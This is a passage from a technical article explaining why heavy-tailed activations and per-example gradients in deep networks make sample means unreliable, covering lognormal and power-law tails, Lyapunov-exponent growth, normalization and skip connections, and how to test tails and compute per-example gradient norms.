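# Heavy-tailed activations and gradients in deep networks: why sample means are unreliable and how to estimate them better

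## Activations, gradients and heavy tails: the background

A quantity has a heavy tail when its extreme values are much more common than they would be under a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. In a deep neural network, both the internal signals (activations) and the signals that drive training (gradients) can have heavy tails, with most inputs producing values of ordinary size and a few producing values hundreds or thousands of times larger. People who train or study networks rarely know the true average, so they estimate it from a sample. If a few rare values make up most of the total, the estimate depends on whether the sample includes them. Researchers have disagreed since about 2019 over how common heavy tails are in gradients, partly because they measured different things and called them by the same name.

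### The forward and backward pass

A deep network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a vector of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases and applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry. A common choice of function, the ReLU, sets negative entries to zero and leaves the rest alone. Layer k computes

z_k = h_(k−1) W_k + b_k, and then h_k = φ(z_k),

where h_(k−1) is the output of the layer before and φ is the nonlinear function. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, which training adjusts. The numbers in z_k and h_k are activations, and they change with every input. In a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, the input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer holds one vector of activations, the hidden state, per token. A layer statistic is any number that summarises a layer's activations,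 such as the mean, variance or norm (length) of a channel, a token vector or the whole layer.

The forward pass ends in a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the output was. Training then needs the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. The backward pass computes it from the last layer to the first. At layer k, it multiplies the loss derivative for z_(k+1) by the transpose of W_(k+1) and then by the slope of φ at z_k to get the derivative for z_k. It then multiplies that derivative by the incoming activations h_(k−1) to get the gradient for W_k. Each weight's gradient is therefore the product of an activation and a loss derivative, and either one can make it large.

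The *Backpropagation* section of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning gives a two-layer example. The input (1, 2) produces z = (−1, 2), the ReLU turns this into (0, 2), and output weights of 2 and −1 give an output of −2. The target is 0 and the loss is half the squared error, so the loss is 2 and the gradient for the two output weights is (0, −4). If the input is (10, 20) instead, the activations grow tenfold, the output is −20, and the gradient is (0, −400), a hundred times larger. Each of these is a per-example gradient, meaning the gradient of the loss on one training example. Their average is (0, −202), and the second example contributes 99% of it. The second input was ten times larger than the first, but deep networks can produce such gaps even between inputs of similar size, because layers amplify some inputs more than others.

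### Where the averages come in

The training objective is the average loss over a dataset, so the full gradient is the average of all the per-example gradients. Computing it at every step would take too much computation. According to *Stochastic and Minibatch Gradient Descent* in Dive into Deep Learning, a standard run of the image classifier ResNet-50 makes 450,000 updates on minibatches of 256 images, and using all 1.28 million images for each update would take 5,000 times as much computation. Stochastic gradient descent instead draws b examples and averages their gradients. This minibatch gradient is a sample mean, the ordinary average of the observed values, used to estimate the mean of the whole population. It is unbiased, meaning that it equals the full gradient on average over many draws.

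The gradient of a minibatch differs from the full gradient by some amount, called the gradient noise. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the per-example gradients and b is the batch size, the expected squared length of the noise is tr Σ / b, where tr Σ adds up the variances of the gradient's components. When the batch is drawn without replacement from a dataset of n examples, as it usually is, this is multiplied by (n − b)/(n − 1), which is close to 1 for small batches. With a constant learning rate η (the step size), the noise keeps the loss near a minimum above its lowest value by roughly η tr Σ / (4b). In the textbook's test on 1,500 wind-tunnel measurements, the predicted excess was 0.0041 and the measured excess was 0.0042.

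Normalization layers take averages inside the network. Batch normalization subtracts each feature's minibatch mean and divides by its minibatch standard deviation; at prediction time it uses running averages of these statistics instead. Dive into Deep Learning's *Normalization Layers* gives ImageNet results that show how much the sample size matters. A ResNet-50 with batch normalization had a 23.6% error rate with 32 images per processor and 34.7% with two, while group normalization, which uses no statistics from other examples, stayed at 24.1%. In a convolutional layer, a channel of 28 × 28 positions over 128 images pools 100,352 numbers, but the sample is smaller than it looks because each image contributes 784 of them, including any strange one. Layer normalization averages over the features of a single example, so it doesn't depend on other examples, but a single huge feature can still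 dominate the average.

Some engineers also estimate gradient noise to choose a batch size. In 2018, McCandlish and colleagues proposed the gradient noise scale, tr Σ / |G|², where G is the full gradient. The idea is that averaging more examples helps while the noise is larger than the signal. In *OpenGNS*, Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded this scale over 433 training runs with almost no extra computation. Each of several processors already computes a gradient on its own small batch, so they estimated tr Σ from the difference between the squared norm of a small-batch gradient and that of the averaged gradient. They smoothed the noisy readings over time.

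*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured directly how large a batch language models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters could take before the loss suffered, and found that the noise scale underestimated that size by several orders of magnitude. Aach and colleagues also find the noise scale too low for generative models, but too high for image classification. Merrill and colleagues attribute the error to the formula's assumptions of plain gradient descent and a loss surface equally curved in all directions. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) accordingly treats the scale as a useful intuition, not an exact estimator. Heavy tails would be a separate problem, because tr Σ depends on the squares of the per-example gradients, so an extreme example distorts the estimated noise more than it distorts the gradient.

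Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of a network do, and they use averages as neutral stand-ins for activations. To test whether a component matters, they remove its contribution and watch the output. They can set its activation to zero or replace it with its mean over a reference set of inputs, which is called mean ablation. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, reached the same conclusions with zeros and with means, but the choice can affect results. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests methods for finding backup components in the small language model GPT-2, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ablating components one at a time scored 0.603 with zeros and 0.753 with means, although the paper's own method stayed above 0.94 with either.

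The reference sets are often fairly small. *Conditional Co-Ablation* computes its means from 96 prompts, pooling over all token positions. For one of its tasks, *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) uses 1,024 prompt pairs and computes a separate mean for each position.

### Mean, variance, standard error and kurtosis

The mean μ of a distribution is its long-run average, and the variance σ² is the average squared distance from μ. The standard deviation σ is the square root of the variance. The standard error is the standard deviation of the sample mean over repeated samples. For n independent draws, it equals σ/√n, provided the variance is finite. In practice σ is unknown, so people use the standard deviation of the sample instead.

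Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by σ⁴. It equals 3 for a Gaussian, and rare values far from the mean increase it quickly. Some papers rescale it. For example, *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (Garg, Zhanson and colleagues, 2021), a study of a reinforcement-learning algorithm, reports the fourth root of kurtosis, so its Gaussian baseline is about 1.31.

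If 999 of 1,000 numbers equal 1 and the other equals 10,000, their mean is 10.999, their median is 1, their standard deviation is about 316 and their kurtosis is about 998. A random sample of 100 of these numbers, drawn without replacement, misses the large value nine times in ten. Every such sample has a mean of exactly 1 and a variance of 0, so its estimated standard error is also 0 and a researcher would have no warning that the mean is wrong. One time in ten, the sample includes the 10,000 and its mean is about 101. The sample mean is unbiased because it averages out to 10.999 over many draws, but no single sample of 100 has a mean near 11.

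In this example, the true standard error is 30, but the error is usually 10 and occasionally 90. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, point out that an expected error can mislead when the errors are not concentrated around it. They prefer to bound the error with a stated probability. For a sample mean, this bound is much larger when we know only that the variance is finite.

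### Two kinds of heavy tail

A tail is a property of the distribution behind the data. Any finite sample, such as a list of 1,000 numbers, has a largest value and so, strictly, no tail. Two families of distributions matter most for deep networks.

A lognormal variable is one whose logarithm is Gaussian:

X = exp(μ + √β · Z), with Z a standard Gaussian.

Here μ is the mean of the logarithm, and β, the log-variance, determines how heavy the tail is. Lognormals arise when many independent factors multiply, since their logarithms add. Every moment is finite (the k-th moment is the average of X to the power k), so the variance and standard error exist. But when β is large, a few large values contribute much of the total. The median is e^μ and the mean is e^(μ + β/2), so the mean is 1.6 times the median at β = 1, 7.4 times at β = 4 and 90 times at β = 9. Half of the expected total comes from values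 above e^(μ + β), which make up 2.3% of draws at β = 4 and about one in 740 at β = 9.

A power law has a tail that shrinks only polynomially:

P(X > x) ~ x^(−α) for large x.

The exponent α is the tail index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. Moments of order α and above are infinite. At α = 5 the mean, variance and kurtosis are all finite. At α = 3 the variance is finite but the kurtosis is infinite. At α = 1.5 the variance is also infinite. The sample mean still approaches the true mean as the sample grows, but no standard error describes its accuracy. Below α = 1 there is no finite mean.

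Any finite dataset has a finite sample variance, so infinite variance can't be observed directly. When the underlying variance is infinite, the sample variance keeps jumping upward as more data arrive. A lognormal with a large β has finite variance but can look much the same over the range that a sample covers.

Some authors reserve "heavy-tailed" for distributions with infinite variance, while others include the lognormal, so the term alone doesn't establish whether a standard error exists. Notation also varies. *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2022) uses β for the exponent of the probability density, which equals α + 1 and is unrelated to log-variance.

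### Tails over what?

A tail is also defined over a population, the set of things that vary while the rest stays fixed. Five populations recur in work on deep networks, and a heavy tail over one does not imply a heavy tail over another.

- Over examples, the weights stay fixed and the input changes. If one image has a gradient a thousand times longer than the others but pointing the same way, the tail over examples is heavy and the spread over parameters is the same for every image.
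- Over tokens, the position within a text changes. A first token with a giant activation in every prompt makes the tail over tokens heavy, yet that activation hardly varies over examples.
- Over parameters, one looks at the entries of a single gradient vector. A network may have first-layer gradients a thousand times larger than its last-layer gradients on every example, and no example then stands out.
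- Over training steps, the weights themselves change. A few steps at which the loss jumps for all examples alike produce a heavy tail over steps and none over the examples at any one step.
- Over random weight draws, the input stays fixed and one redraws the initial weights. In a linear network with a single unit per layer, the output is the input times the product of all the weights; that product can be close to lognormal over draws, while within any one draw every input gets the same multiplier.

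In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a few activations up to 100,000 times larger than the others. In LLaMA2-7B, they occur in two fixed coordinates of the hidden state, at the starting token and at the first full stop or line break. Their values stay largely constant whatever the input. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports the same constancy in Qwen3-4B, which has no dedicated starting token. The mean of such a coordinate at one of these positions is easy to estimate from a few prompts, but the mean pooled over all positions is far from the value at any token. If one position in 20 holds 1,000 and the rest hold about 1, the pooled mean is about 51.

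Xie and colleagues froze the weights of LeNet, a small image classifier, and recorded its gradient on 5,000 minibatches of 100 images. For a randomly initialised network on CIFAR-10 images, the entries of a single gradient were compatible with a power law in 81.8% of minibatches. They also tested how each parameter's gradient varied across minibatches. These gradients were compatible with a power law for none of the parameters and with a Gaussian for 66.8% of them. These results are weak evidence about the gradients of single images, because averaging over 100 images can hide heavy tails.

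The result has not settled the question for language models. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) reports heavy-tailed noise across minibatches for a small GPT-style model, estimating the tail index with the method Simsekli and colleagues used in 2019. Xie and colleagues object that the 2019 work fitted one index to all parameters, which assumes the noise is the same size in each, and they interpret its evidence as describing the distribution across parameters. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) cites the 2019 work for a power law in gradient norms across training steps.

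## Why a few inputs can dominate: signal growth that depends on the input

Heavy tails across examples make minibatch gradients and mean activations unreliable. A deep network can produce these tails even from inputs of similar size, because each layer multiplies the signal by a factor that differs slightly from input to input, and these differences compound with depth.

### Growth as a sum of logarithms

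Take one input x and change it by a tiny amount dx. Layer k receives a small change dh_(k−1) and passes on

dh_k = dh_(k−1) W_k D_k,

where D_k is a diagonal matrix holding the slopes of the nonlinear function at z_k. For a ReLU, the slope is 1 where z_k is positive and 0 elsewhere, so D_k keeps the active units and deletes the rest. Over L layers, the change at the output is

dh_L = dx J(x), with J(x) = W_1 D_1 W_2 D_2 ⋯ W_L D_L.

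J(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each output coordinate with respect to each input coordinate. The weight matrices are the same for every x, but the D_k depend on x through z_k. In a plain feedforward network, the Jacobian therefore varies with x only through the D_k.

The backward pass uses the same matrices, transposed and in reverse order. If δ_k is the loss derivative at z_k, the length of one example's gradient for W_k is |h_(k−1)| · |δ_k|, and its logarithm is a sum:

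log |gradient for W_k| = log |h_(k−1)| + log |δ_k|.

The first term contains the growth over the layers below k, and the second contains the growth over the layers above k plus the logarithm of the output error. So the gradient at any layer includes growth from nearly the whole depth of the network. In a ReLU network without biases, the activations satisfy h_L = x J(x), so they grow by the same product as small changes to the input.

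The gain G(x) = |dh_L| / |dx| is a product of L one-layer gains g_k(x), and therefore

log G(x) = log g_1(x) + … + log g_L(x) = L · λ(x),

where λ(x) is the average growth rate per layer. For the direction that J(x) stretches most, λ(x) is the finite-time Lyapunov exponent. The name comes from the theory of dynamical systems, with the layer index in the role of time. A difference of 0.05 in λ between two inputs looks negligible. After 100 layers it is a difference of 5 in the log-gain, so a small change to one input has grown 148 times more than the same change to the other. In squared length the ratio is about 22,000.

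A ReLU network can produce such differences solely because different inputs activate different units. Suppose the weights are scaled so that a layer preserves squared length when half of its units are active, and each active unit contributes equally. If an input activates 52% of the units in every layer, its squared length is multiplied by 1.04 per layer. If it activates 48%, the factor is 0.96. After 50 layers, the total factors are 7.1 and 0.13, a ratio of 55. This kind of exponential growth, at a rate that differs between inputs, is called input-dependent divergence.

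How fast the gains of different inputs move apart depends on whether the differences between inputs persist from layer to layer. If one input is slightly more active than another in every layer, the gap in log-gain grows in proportion to L. If the deviations in different layers are independent, they partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the log-gain grows like √L. The spread of the growth rate λ across inputs then shrinks like 1/√L, even though the gains continue to move apart.

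### Which tail the sum produces

When many layers contribute independent terms of similar size to the log-gain, the central limit theorem pushes it towards a Gaussian. If the log-gain is Gaussian over some population, the gain is lognormal. Squaring the gain doubles its logarithm and so quadruples the variance of that logarithm, which gives squared gradient lengths a much heavier tail than the lengths themselves.

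The central limit theorem describes the middle of a sum's distribution better than its edges, and the edges matter here. Suppose the log-gain S has an exponential tail of rate a, so that P(S > s) ≈ C e^(−as) for large s. The gain is e^S, and

P(G > x) = P(S > log x) ≈ C e^(−a log x) = C x^(−a).

That is a power law with tail index a. The squared gain has tail index a/2, so when a is between 2 and 4, the gain has finite variance but its square has infinite variance.

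The log of the gain can have an exponential tail, and the gain itself a power-law tail, when the signal grows for a random number of layers. Suppose some inputs enter a regime in which every layer multiplies the signal by 1.1, and they leave it with probability 0.1 at each layer. The probability of staying for k layers is 0.9^k and the gain is then 1.1^k, so the tail index is −log 0.9 / log 1.1, or about 1.1. In a network of 100 layers the gain cannot exceed 1.1^100, about 14,000, so the power law stops there. Any real network has finite depth and finite weights, which limit the gain, so its variance over inputs is finite. A power law with infinite variance can describe the gain only below that limit, though a sample may contain no inputs that reach it.

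A lognormal gain can look like such a power law over a wide range. If the log of the gain has variance 5, the slope of its tail on a log-log plot stays shallower than −2 out to roughly the largest of 100,000 samples. A power law with a slope that shallow has infinite variance.

### How far random weights spread the gain

For a network that has just been initialised, theory gives the log-variance as a function of depth and width. Hanin and Nica (2018), in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, considered a fully connected ReLU network with layer widths n_0, n_1, …, n_d. The weights are independent, symmetric around zero, and have variance 2 divided by the number of incoming units, which is a standard choice. Fix one input x and one direction u of length 1, and redraw the weights many times. Then

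(n_0 / n_d) · |u J(x)|² ≈ exp(N(−β/2, β)),

where N(m, v) stands for a Gaussian with mean m and variance v. With Gaussian weights,

β = 5 · (1/n_1 + 1/n_2 + … + 1/n_d).

Weights from another distribution add one term to β, which depends on their fourth moment and involves only the first layer. (The corollary that restates the result for ReLU networks prints the width ratio upside down. The version in the main theorem is the one that makes the mean equal to 1.)

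The number 5 comes from a calculation for one layer. Each of the n units receives a Gaussian number g, with variance 1 after rescaling. The ReLU keeps it with probability one half, and the weight scaling multiplies the squared value by 2. The layer's squared gain is therefore the average over n units of 2ξg², where ξ is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The mean of 2ξg² is 2 · ½ · 1 = 1, and the mean of its square is 4 · ½ · 3 = 6, so its variance is 5 and the average over n units has variance 5/n. For a small deviation ε, log(1 + ε) is close to ε − ε²/2, so each layer adds a term with variance about 5/n and mean about −5/(2n) to the logarithm. Summing over layers gives variance β and mean −β/2. The same calculation for a linear network, which keeps every unit, gives 2 instead of 5, so more than half of the variance in a ReLU network comes from the random on–off pattern.

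The calculation treats that pattern as a set of coin tosses, although in the network it depends on the weights and the input. Hanin and Nica justify this by flipping the signs of the weights at random. The flips leave a symmetric weight distribution unchanged, and they make the on–off patterns of all layers behave like independent fair coin tosses, whatever the input.

The mean of the normalised squared gain is 1 at every β, because as the variance of its logarithm grows, the mean of the logarithm falls by just enough to offset it. The median is e^(−β/2), so the signal shrinks in a typical draw, and a few draws with large gains keep the mean at 1. The table compares two networks with the same width in every layer.

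| Normalised squared gain, over weight draws | Depth 50, width 256 | Depth 100, width 100 |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.98 | 5 |
| Mean | 1 | 1 |
| Median | 0.61 | 0.082 |
| Share of draws above the mean | 31% | 13% |
| Largest draws that carry half of the expected total | 16% | 1.3% |

The mean is 1.6 times the median in the first network and 12 times the median in the second, where an average would also need far more draws to become stable. The growth rates behind the second column vary little between draws. The logarithm of the length (not the squared length) changes by −0.0125 per layer on average, with a standard deviation of 0.011, so about two-thirds of draws have a rate between −0.024 and −0.001.

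The lognormal approximation improves as the layers get wider. With Gaussian weights, the one-layer calculation gives the exact second moment of the normalised squared gain, (1 + 5/n)^d. This is 2.63 for the first network and 131 for the second, while the lognormal gives 2.66 and 148. The theorem's bound on the distance between the true distribution and the lognormal shrinks only as the fifth root of Σ 1/n_i², and Hanin and Nica leave its constants unspecified, so it does not guarantee that the lognormal is accurate in the tail for any particular network.

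The theorem lets depth and width grow together in proportion, which gives a lognormal with a finite β. If the width goes to infinity first, each layer's gain becomes exactly 1 and the spread disappears, so theories of infinitely wide networks do not include it. If the depth goes to infinity at a fixed width, the log-gain drifts without limit.

### Many inputs, one set of weights

In Hanin and Nica's theorem, the weights are random and the input is fixed. Someone who trains or studies a network has one draw of the weights and many inputs. The theorem gives a tail over those inputs only if the same weights scale different inputs by different amounts. If the weights scale every input by the same factor, as in the single-unit linear network described earlier, no input stands out. Hanin and Nica leave the joint distribution over several inputs as an open question.

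If the activations of two inputs point in the same direction, a layer multiplies both by the same factor. If they are at right angles, Gaussian weights give them independent factors. The tail over inputs therefore depends on how much the activations of different inputs still differ in direction as they pass through the layers.

In a deep plain ReLU network at initialisation, different inputs come to activate nearly the same units. Labatie (2019), in *Characterizing Well-Behaved vs. Pathological Deep Neural Networks*, followed the activations of random networks with 200 layers of 512 units. Their effective rank, which is the total variance over inputs divided by the variance in the single most variable direction, fell towards 1, so the activations of all inputs ended up along one line. By then each unit was either active for nearly every input or inactive for nearly every input, and the extra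 layers acted as one linear map. In networks 128 units wide, Labatie also found that the mean squared activation over the whole dataset was nearly lognormal over weight draws. If inputs had received independent gains, averaging over the dataset would have removed most of that variation. Much of β in deep plain networks at initialisation is therefore a multiplier that inputs share.

In *The Neural Covariance SDE*, Li, Nica and Roy (2022) study the covariance matrix of the last hidden layer for several inputs at once. Its diagonal entries are the squared lengths of each input's activations, and its other entries measure how similar two inputs' activations are. When depth and width grow together, this random matrix follows a stochastic differential equation, which describes a quantity that changes in many tiny random steps, with depth in the role of time. In their simulations, the equation closely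 matched the distribution in finite networks. It also gives an exact condition on the activation function for activation lengths to explode or vanish.

The result requires a "shaped" activation function, which is closer to a straight line in deeper networks. Without shaping, the covariance matrix degenerates in the limit, as the activations did in Labatie's plain networks. The equation fills part of the gap that Hanin and Nica left, but only for the forward signal of one family of networks before training.

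### Trained networks: ridges at the decision boundary

After training, the gain depends on what the network has learned. In *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023) trained fully connected networks with tanh activations on 40,000 points in the plane, split into two classes by a circular boundary. They kept a tenth of the points for testing, and every network classified at least 98% of points correctly. They then computed the largest finite-time Lyapunov exponent at each point of the plane.

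In narrow, deep networks, the exponents formed ridges of large values along the boundary between the classes. Away from the boundary, a small shift of the input hardly changes the output. At the boundary, the output has to change from one class to the other over a short distance, which requires a large gain. The total log-gain on the ridge, Lλ, rose with depth and then levelled off. Storm and colleagues explain that training stops increasing the gain once the network stretches the gap between neighbouring training points on opposite sides of the boundary to an output difference of about 1. The size of the gap therefore limits how much more the signal can grow for boundary inputs than for other inputs.

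The ridges faded as the networks got wider, because at a fixed depth the largest stretching factor approaches the same value for every input. Storm and colleagues suggest that a wide network instead separates the classes by spreading the inputs through the many dimensions of its hidden layers. To support this, they left two hidden layers at their random values and trained only the output weights. The classification error fell as the hidden layers widened, though training the whole network still gave a lower error.

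Training also moved the exponents towards zero. Storm and colleagues trained networks with eight hidden layers of 50 neurons, starting from three weight scales. With small initial weights, most exponents were negative at first, which slows learning because gradients shrink as they propagate backwards. In all three cases, the distribution of exponents over inputs ended up centred near zero. This removes the overall trend towards growth or decay, but individual inputs can still differ. Over eight layers, an exponent of +0.5 gives a gain of about 55, and one of −0.5 gives a gain of about 0.02.

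A classical theorem guarantees that the exponent converges to the same limit for every input as depth L goes to infinity. The gains can still differ widely between inputs, because the log-gain is L times the exponent. Differences in the exponent that shrink like 1/√L therefore produce a spread in the log-gain that grows like √L.

Storm and colleagues found a similar pattern in a harder problem, classifying MNIST images of handwritten digits, with a network of 16 hidden layers of 20 neurons that reached 98.88% accuracy. The exponents were very small or negative in the middle of each digit's cluster and much larger between clusters. Test images with larger exponents had higher error rates. They also had higher predictive uncertainty, measured over ten networks trained from different starting weights. When Storm and colleagues changed an image of a 9 step by step towards a 4, the exponent rose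 as the image approached the boundary and fell again beyond it.

These maps suggest why a few examples could dominate a gradient. The per-example gradient is the product of the Jacobian and the output error. An input near the boundary has a large Jacobian and usually a large output error, while both are small for an input that the network classifies confidently and correctly. Late in training, most of the gradient would then come from a minority of ambiguous or mislabelled examples. Storm and colleagues mapped exponents but did not fit a tail to per-example gradients, so their work supports the mechanism but does not establish the shape of the tail. A width of 20 for 16 layers is also very narrow, with a depth-to-width ratio of 0.8, compared with 0.2 for the network of depth 50 and width 256.

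Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, don't remove the ridges. Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026), in *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, studied networks with continuous depth; networks with skip connections are the discrete-step version. On two-dimensional classification tasks, they found the same ridge of large exponents at the class boundary. Adding a penalty on exponents far from zero to the training loss suppressed the ridge and made the network less sensitive to small, deliberately chosen changes to the input, so the spread of gains over inputs depends partly on how the network is trained.

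### Batch normalization and outlying inputs

Batch normalization can leave a few inputs with much larger activations than the rest. It rescales each channel so that its variance over inputs is 1, but it uses the same mean and standard deviation for every input. If one input lies 50 times further from the mean than another before the rescaling, it still does afterwards.

Labatie examined random feedforward networks with batch normalisation, again with 200 layers of 512 units. He normalised with the statistics of the whole data distribution, so small batches did not affect the results. The normalised pre-activations (the values just before the ReLU) became fat-tailed over inputs and positions as depth grew. Their fourth moment, which is the kurtosis because the variance is fixed at 1, became large, and their mean absolute value became small. Most inputs gave values close to zero, and a few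 gave values far from it.

A plain ReLU network avoids this outcome at initialisation because its inputs collapse onto a line and are treated alike. Batch normalization keeps each channel centred on zero, where the ReLU switches on and off, so the units keep treating inputs differently at every layer. It also amplifies the directions in which the signal varies least. Labatie found that small perturbations in batch-normalized networks grew exponentially relative to the signal. Of the random networks discussed here, these come closest to pure input-dependent divergence, where the weights are fixed and the tail is over inputs. They are also unusual, because networks with hundreds of layers almost always have skip connections.

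Batch normalization with ReLU has a second, distinct effect on gradients. Paik and Choi (2023) show in *The Disharmony between BN and ReLU Causes Gradient Explosion* that at initialisation the gradient grows by a factor of about √(π/(π−1)), or 1.21, for each layer it travels back. The ReLU halves the variance of the backward signal, but it leaves only (π−1)/(2π), about 34%, of the variance of the forward signal. The next batch normalization scales the forward variance back up to 1. The same scaling also multiplies the backward signal, which more than makes up for the halving.

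A growth factor of 1.21 per layer compounds to about 14,000 over 50 layers. Paik and Choi measured rates close to 1.21 in plain networks and lower rates in networks with skip connections. They saw no gradient explosion in architectures without batch normalization, including transformers. The explosion fades quickly in the early stages of training, mainly, they argue, because the activations become correlated with each other. Since the rate is an average over inputs, it makes gradients much larger in early layers than in late ones, which produces a tail over parameters rather than over examples.

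### Large gradients that all inputs share

In *Understanding Batch Normalization*, Bjorck, Gomes and colleagues (2018) found heavier tails in networks without batch normalization, which seems to be the opposite of Labatie's result. They drew histograms of the gradient at initialisation for layer 55 of a 110-layer network with skip connections, using CIFAR-10 images. Without batch normalization, the values were almost a hundred times larger and had much heavier tails. The histograms run over the weights of one convolutional kernel, so they show a tail over parameters, for a gradient already summed over a batch.

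They also checked whether the gradient depended on the input. For each weight, the gradient is a sum of terms over images and positions. They compared the sum of the absolute values of these terms with the absolute value of their sum. The two are equal if all the terms have the same sign, but the first is much larger if the signs are random, because the terms cancel in the second. In layers 18, 54 and 90, the ratio of the first to the second was 1.7, 2.6 and 2.1 without batch normalization, and 252, 113 and 41 with it.

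Bjorck and colleagues conclude that the terms in the unnormalised network are similar across images and positions, so its gradient is largely independent of the input. The ratio alone can't prove this, because one enormous term would also bring it close to 1, but other evidence in the paper supports their reading. At the output layer, the unnormalised network predicted the same class for almost every image, and the gradient pushed that class down for all images except those that belonged to it. A large gradient that is similar for nearly every image is easy to estimate from a small batch, but it still hinders training because it forces a small learning rate. The unnormalised network needed a rate of 0.0001, while the normalised one trained at 0.1.

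Gradient scale also differed consistently between channels. In layer 45, some channels had large gradients for all their weights and others had very small ones, and Bjorck and colleagues relate this to channels with large mean activations. These differences would give the histogram a heavy tail even if every image in the batch produced the same gradient. Their finding therefore doesn't conflict with Labatie's, because the two concern different populations in different architectures.

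### What depth, width, skip connections and normalization do to β

In plain networks, β is proportional to depth and inversely proportional to width. In *Which Neural Net Architectures Give Rise to Exploding and Vanishing Gradients?*, Hanin (2018) showed that the sum of the reciprocals of the hidden widths determines whether the gradients of a random ReLU network fluctuate wildly. One narrow layer can therefore add a lot to β. A layer with 10 units adds 0.5, about as much as 26 layers of 256 units. For a given depth and total number of hidden units, the sum is smallest when all layers have the same width.

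Hanin proved this for two populations. Across weight draws, the fluctuations of each entry of the Jacobian are exponential in the sum. Within a single typical draw, the variation of the squared entries across pairs of input and output units is also exponential in the sum. He also reprints an MNIST experiment, with 100 runs per architecture, in which networks with a larger sum took more epochs (passes through the data) to reach 20% accuracy. The analysis holds at one fixed input and excludes convolutional, recurrent and residual networks.

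With a skip connection, each block adds to the signal instead of replacing it, so the signal's squared length can vary much less. Suppose a signal u has length 1 and n coordinates, and a block adds a random Gaussian vector r whose expected squared length is a². The new squared length is 1 + 2(u · r) + |r|². Its variance is about 4a²/n when a is small, compared with 5/n for a plain ReLU layer. If a² is 1/L in a network of L blocks, the contributions add up to about 4/n at any depth. At width 100 and depth 100, β is then about 0.04, compared with 5 for a plain network.

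Skip connections with batch normalization inside each block have a similar effect without requiring a choice of a. The signal accumulates as blocks add to it, so each new block contributes a smaller fraction of the total, roughly 1/(l + 1) at block l. Labatie shows that the sensitivity to perturbations then grows as a power of the depth instead of exponentially. In his experiments on such networks with 500 two-layer blocks, 512 units wide, the pre-activations stayed close to Gaussian over inputs, and the signal kept varying in many directions.

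When Bjorck and colleagues removed normalization but kept the skip connections, the channel means and variances grew almost exponentially with depth, even before training. During an update that made training diverge, activations in layer 80 became orders of magnitude larger than those in layer 8.

Transformers use layer normalization, which divides each token's vector by its own standard deviation. Unlike batch normalization, it removes differences in scale between inputs at the point where it acts. In most current designs it acts inside each block, and the sum that runs along the skip connections stays unnormalised. It also doesn't stop a small perturbation from growing relative to the signal, since it scales both by the same factor. (Massive activations have another cause, since they hardly vary with the input.)

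Measurements on trained language models are recent and small in scale. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) computed Lyapunov exponents for public checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 6 and 12 layers, from initialisation to the end of training. The layer exponent measures how strongly a layer stretches its most sensitive direction, beyond the growth of the signal itself. Its average over layers rose from 0.75 to 2.32 in the smaller model and from 0.59 to 2.17 in the larger one, so the average layer became more sensitive. The exponent of the whole stack rose much less, from 0.87 to about 1.1 and from 0.45 to 0.58, because the directions that consecutive layers stretch most became less aligned.

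In the smaller model, a per-layer exponent of 1.1 over 6 layers gives a total gain of about 700 in the most sensitive direction. In the larger model, an exponent of 0.58 over 12 layers gives a gain of about 1,000. If the most sensitive directions of successive layers had lined up, the smaller model's gain would have been close to 10^8. These trained models are still sensitive despite skip connections and normalization, but the misalignment between layers keeps the total gain far below its maximum.

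Farid averaged over eight prompts of 16 tokens each. Eight prompts are enough to estimate a typical growth rate but too few to show whether the signal grows much faster for one prompt in a thousand, and the tail over inputs depends on such rare prompts.

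## How to test whether the tail is heavy

Testing for a heavy tail takes thousands of values from one clearly defined population, because a sample of eight prompts will almost never include a one-in-a-thousand event. The steps are to choose the population, collect the values with the weights frozen, plot them on a logarithmic scale, and only then estimate the tail index.

A tail test should sample from the same population as the mean being checked. For a minibatch gradient, that population is the training examples at one checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). If the weights change during collection, the measured tail reflects variation across training steps as well as across examples. For a mean activation, the population is the prompts or tokens being averaged. Tokens from the same prompt resemble each other, so 1,000 tokens from ten prompts give much less evidence than one token from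 each of 1,000 prompts. Even a sample of 1,000 independent values has only ten in the top 1%, which is little evidence about the tail.

For gradients, the most convenient value to test is the norm of each per-example gradient, because it gives one number per example. The norm's tail also affects whether the total variance of the gradient noise, tr Σ, is finite. If the norm has a power-law tail, tr Σ is finite only when the tail index is above 2.

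### Collecting per-example gradients

Standard software returns the gradient summed or averaged over a batch. Running the backward pass on one example at a time gives the individual gradients, but it is slow because processors are efficient only on large batches. *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations* (Goodfellow, 2015) gives a shortcut for fully connected layers. One example's gradient for W_k has norm |h_(k−1)| · |δ_k|, and a single backward pass over the batch already produces both factors. Adding the squared norms over the layers and taking the square root gives the norm of the whole gradient. For layers 1,000 units wide, the extra work is roughly a thousandth of the backward pass. In the two-layer example from Dive into Deep Learning, the hidden activations (0, 2) have norm 2 and the loss derivative is −2, so the gradient norm is 4, which matches the gradient (0, −4). If the software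 averages the loss over B examples, each squared norm must be multiplied by B².

In a transformer, the same weight matrix acts on every token, so one example's gradient is a sum with one term per token and the shortcut fails. With x_t and δ_t as the input and loss derivative at token t, the squared norm is

Σ_t Σ_u (x_t · x_u)(δ_t · δ_u),

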